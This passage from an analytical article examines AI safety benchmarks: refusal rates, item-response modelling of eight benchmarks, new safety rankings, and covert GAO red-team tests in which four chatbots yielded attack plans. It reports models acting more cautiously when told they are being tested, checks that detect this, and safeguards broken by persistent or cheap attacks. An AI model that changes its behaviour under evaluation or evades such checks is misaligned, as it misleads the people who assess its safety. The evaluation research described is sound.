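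However, removing part of a model isn't the same as training it to refuse. A model could have a single mechanism for producing harmful answers and still fail to recognize when it should refuse an unfamiliar request. The researchers also ran these comparisons only when at least 50 AdvBench requests remained in the starting category, so they could not start from subjects that AdvBench neglects.

A perfect version of the training experiment could show that a different mix of training examples produces a different model, but only the companies' own records could show whether they chose their examples, or their final models, with a particular benchmark in mind.

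## How test content changes reported safety

A benchmark can change how safe a model appears even if it doesn't affect how the developer trains it. In September 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on a wide range of subjects, with mixed results.

| What Anthropic tested | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
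| Longer conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | About the same |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse, but within the margin of error |
| Malicious requests to the model working as an agent | Refused the smallest share of any model tested |

Opus 5.5 also gave the most help with harmless and dual-use security tasks when it worked as an agent, so it may refuse less of everything in that setting rather than be worse at recognizing malice. Anthropic reports both the good and bad results, but a less careful company could call the same model safer or less safe than the last one by choosing which results to publicize.

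### Who reports which tests

Model releases used to involve few of the published safety tests. In an early count cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found 102 safety datasets published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. In 2026, Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers reported results on capability tests, but reporting on responsible AI still lagged behind.

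Anthropic's main refusal results now come from its own standard tests, which follow its usage policy. OpenAI's safe completion rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from conversations that its earlier models handled badly. Each company can use its results to compare its new model with its last one, but readers can't compare Anthropic's percentage with OpenAI's because the requests and the rules for a good answer differ.

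A refusal score also depends on which product the tester used. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A biology test could give the two very different scores.

Outside raters avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same test. They differ in what they test and how they combine the results:

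- HELM Safety uses five older benchmarks. At least three of them are saturated, including a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms described on Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page.
- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, averages six tests of high-risk behavior into one Risk Index. One of them measures refusals in virology, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.
- Gray Swan gives each model separate results for chemical and biological misuse.
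- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models, with the help of an independent review panel.

MLCommons grades models against a reference system. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, a model is "Good" if it breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference, and "Very Good" if it does so less than half as often. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which requires a model to break the rules less than 0.1% of the time.

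### What eight benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, is the largest check so far of whether these tests measure the same underlying safety. If they did, it wouldn't matter much which one a rater chose. Two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute sent 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 models, from small open ones to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They removed 188 items that lacked usable answers or that every model handled alike, which left 5,067.

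They then fitted the item response equation given earlier, which estimates each model's ability and two properties of each item. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time and one with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the result is much weaker evidence of which model is more able.

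An item's difficulty does not measure the severity of the harm, because the equation has no term for damage. A request for help with a mass poisoning can be an easy item because nearly every model refuses it, while a request for a mildly deceptive advertisement can be a hard one.

The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of factors that would explain the pattern across 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

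- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of requests in unusual literary styles are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, is at the other.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** This factor covers AdvBench and a set of health-related requests.

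Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. Both were negatively correlated with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A good HarmBench score therefore partly reflects a general tendency to refuse requests.

The third factor is the least convincing. It groups AdvBench with a set of health questions, though AdvBench has much more in common with HarmBench, whose standard items imitate it. AdvBench and the health set are the only two of the eight test sets scored by string matching, so the factor may reflect the scoring method rather than the content of the items. The researchers say that they can't cleanly decide between two and three dimensions, and that their names for the factors are summaries. The finding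 that one dimension is too few doesn't depend on the third factor, since adding the second raised the explained variance by 22 points.

A model's average score across several benchmarks depends on which ones the rater includes. Adding SORRY-Bench to HarmBench mostly counts strictness twice, while adding OR-Bench-Hard partly offsets it.

### Ten items instead of hundreds

The same equation can make a test much shorter. How much an item reveals about a model of ability $\theta$ is

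$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination and $P_j$ is the model's chance of passing. For a model with a 50% chance of passing, an item with a discrimination of 2 is 16 times as informative as one with a discrimination of 0.5. The same item is nearly useless for a much stricter model. If that model's ability is two points above the item's difficulty, it passes 98% of the time and the item gives only 7% as much information.

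An adaptive test chooses items one at a time. It starts with a guess about the model's ability, picks the most informative item for that guess, and updates the guess after each answer. The researchers developed such tests on three-quarters of the models and tried them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. With about ten items, the adaptive tests estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94), at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and by 50 items random selection was at least as good for five of the eight benchmarks.

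The item properties also need careful estimation, because 192 models is a small sample by the standards of educational testing. When the researchers fitted the ordinary equation to half the models and checked it on the other half, the 25 AdvBench items that had seemed to discriminate best kept only 28% of their discrimination. Limiting extreme estimates raised that to 68%.

Short tests make it easy to check a model after every update, but they reuse the full benchmark's choice of harms and can widen its gaps in coverage. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of harm, so a ten-item test leaves at least 34 of them untested. Choosing items for their discrimination, meaning how well they separate stricter models from more permissive ones, favors items on which failures follow the general pattern. A weapons request that otherwise strict models answer would have low discrimination, so the procedure would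 tend to drop it, even though it may be the item an evaluator most needs.

The researchers also used the equation to look for models that behave differently when tested. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which raised estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 points. An increase of that size would raise a model's pass rate from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. Two checks together detected at least 94% of these runs. One looked for unusual combinations of passes and failures, and the other compared the model with its earlier results. A model trained to evade such checks might be harder to detect.

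### Agreement between tests

Xie and colleagues started SORRY-Bench from ten older datasets, including HarmBench, and both benchmarks consist mostly of obviously harmful requests. Their results would correlate closely even if real attackers made entirely different requests, so the correlation of 0.89 between them isn't good evidence that both track real risk.

Suppose somebody could measure how much harm each model does in the world. If one test has a correlation of $r_1$ with real safety, and the two tests have a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other, the other test's correlation with real safety must lie in the range

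$$r_1r_{12}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_{12}^2)}$$

With $r_{12}=0.89$ and $r_1=0$, the range is −0.46 to 0.46. With $r_1=0.5$, it is 0.05 to 0.84. Agreement between the tests therefore limits how much they can differ in how well they predict harm, but both could be poor predictors. The researchers write that their short tests show only that a full benchmark can be reproduced with fewer items, and that consequential claims about safety need evidence that the scores predict something outside the test.

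That evidence is hard to collect. A company could count the accounts it bans for each model, but popular models attract more criminals and good monitoring catches more of them, so popular or well-monitored models would look worse than they are.

Models with equal scores can also fail on different items. Of the 8,911 possible pairs among the 134 models, 41 were so close in ability that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The median pair among these 41 still got different verdicts on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, since a model doesn't always answer the same way twice. But a few might matter a great deal, and a buyer who compared only the scores would miss them.

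### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its own ranking on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index with five components. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

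The index covers only harms that are "near universally condemned" and have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis worked out a taxonomy of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and two dozen other partners, who helped identify the harms of most concern. Several of the partners make models themselves. The taxonomy has five areas, and the first version of the index draws on two of them:

| Area | In the index now | Postponed |
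|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious use of tools, extracting a model's safety rules |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Sexual imagery made without consent |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design, flattery |
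| Bias | None | Profiling, marginalization |

The company says it postponed most of these because the right answer is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. Postponing them makes the scores easier to defend, since no developer can say that it deliberately allows help with nerve agents. It also removes the requests on which sensible people, and probably models, disagree most. This reason is a strange one for postponing sexual imagery made without consent, which is widely condemned and has many real victims. The company may have postponed that category because most of the models in the ranking write text.

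The index improves on a plain refusal rate by including harmless requests. It takes a "refusal-weighted mean" of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, which gives refusals more influence. The choice of weight can decide the ranking, as results from the original FORTRESS show. Among four models that Knight and colleagues singled out, the lower a model's risk score, the more harmless requests it refused. From lowest risk to highest, the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In an ordinary weighted average, with 100 minus the risk score used in place of the refusal rate, o1 would rank above Claude unless refusals got more than about 69% of the weight.

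If the score is an ordinary weighted average, the two-thirds weight on refusals means that a model that refused every request would score 67, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55. Multiplying the two rates instead would give that model zero.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models locally, without any separate safety filter. This fairly reflects what a determined person would face, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. But it means the ranking compares complete systems from some companies with models alone from others. A buyer running an open model behind a good filter could get much better protection than its score suggests.

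### A test made from real requests

Two days later Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by blind votes, published a safety ranking that tested mostly different harms. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests concern cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations, and only cyberattacks clearly overlap with the first version of the Artificial Analysis index.

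Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models acting as agents in an offline sandbox. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. They complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. A test made up of 80% fraud and 20% cyberattack requests would therefore give an average of 17.4%, while the reverse mix would give 13.1%, even if the models behaved identically.

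In the repeated runs, compliance depended heavily on the individual request. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of requests. If it had been equally likely to fail on every request, the figure would have been about 95%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on some requests, while it consistently refused others, so a different selection of 735 requests could have changed its score substantially.

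Agents are also harder to judge. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused in the end but had already taken some action with a tool. The action may have been harmless, such as opening a file, but a judge that reads only the final message would miss it even if it were harmful.

凤凰网科技 notes that this is a preview and that Arena hasn't yet tested closed models. Arena drew on real conversations, so the wording is more believable than AdvBench's, but its selection of 735 doesn't show how common each kind of request was.

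### The same models in different rankings

Rankings can be compared fairly only when they test the same model versions, and raters often test different ones. GPT-5.5 appears in two rankings. It got a perfect score on AIR-BENCH Live, where a filter blocked every prompt, and 76 out of 100 on an index from EuroSafeAI, a research group. According to EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, the index gives equal weight to each of its dimensions. The group's papers cover political bias, the falsification of history, human rights and socially harmful requests. Neither score is wrong, since a filter designed to stop weapons requests would not be expected to block a misleading account of a historical massacre.

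Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 on the EuroSafeAI index, three points behind GPT-5.5. The gap between Google and OpenAI was far wider in FAR.AI's tests of chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300. Both rankings used the same Gemini version, but FAR.AI's used a newer OpenAI model, so part of the wider gap may reflect real progress by OpenAI.

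A comparison described earlier shows a similar pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much better than Gemini 4 Neon on Gray Swan's chemical test, but the margins of error on the two models' FORTRESS scores overlapped. None of these comparisons isolates the choice of harms, because the tests also use different judges and attacks. The item response study also has this limitation because it used each benchmark's own judge. To isolate the effect, a rater would have to test the same models with the same judge and kind of attack, changing only the subjects of the requests.

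### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Another way to check a model's safety is to try to get something dangerous from it and see whether it works. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026, without the companies' knowledge, and published the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the platforms produced feasible plans for a mass-casualty attack with explosives and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

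GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks provide much stronger evidence of danger than a judge's verdict that an answer looks harmful, although nobody built or carried out anything.

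Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO still got what it wanted. *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (Alder, 2026) reports that one company went over more than 300 of the prompts with GAO and said that about a third had produced benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. By that count, the refusal rate was about 33%, but a measure that also counts benign answers and safe redirections, like Anthropic's harmless response rate, would come close to 100%. Even if three of 300 answers had contained something dangerous, the rate would still be 99%. Someone can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable, and an average over separate answers isn't designed to detect this.

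Explosives were one of the two subjects, even though current models refuse nearly all openly worded requests for bomb-making instructions. Those refusals evidently didn't protect against a person who kept trying for several hours.

The tests are much weaker evidence about uplift. GAO concedes that the information wasn't new and says the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a substantial saving, but GAO's summary describes no team that attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the size of the saving is an estimate. The time needed also depends on the topic and the user's experience.

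The tests also can't show whether refusal scores rank models correctly, because all four platforms failed and there is no difference in outcomes for a score to predict. GAO ran each platform once, on one randomly assigned scenario, and according to ABC News, GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which result. Four failures in four attempts are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as 47%, even if the attempts were a random sample. Alder writes that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the objection seems fair given the single run on each platform.

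All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the tests, which took place in April. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released later, and their safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests in July. To learn whether the newer models' better scores mean better protection, GAO would have to repeat its tests with both scenarios on every platform, several teams for each, and some teams without AI. It could then compare the teams' success rates and times with the refusal scores the companies had published beforehand.
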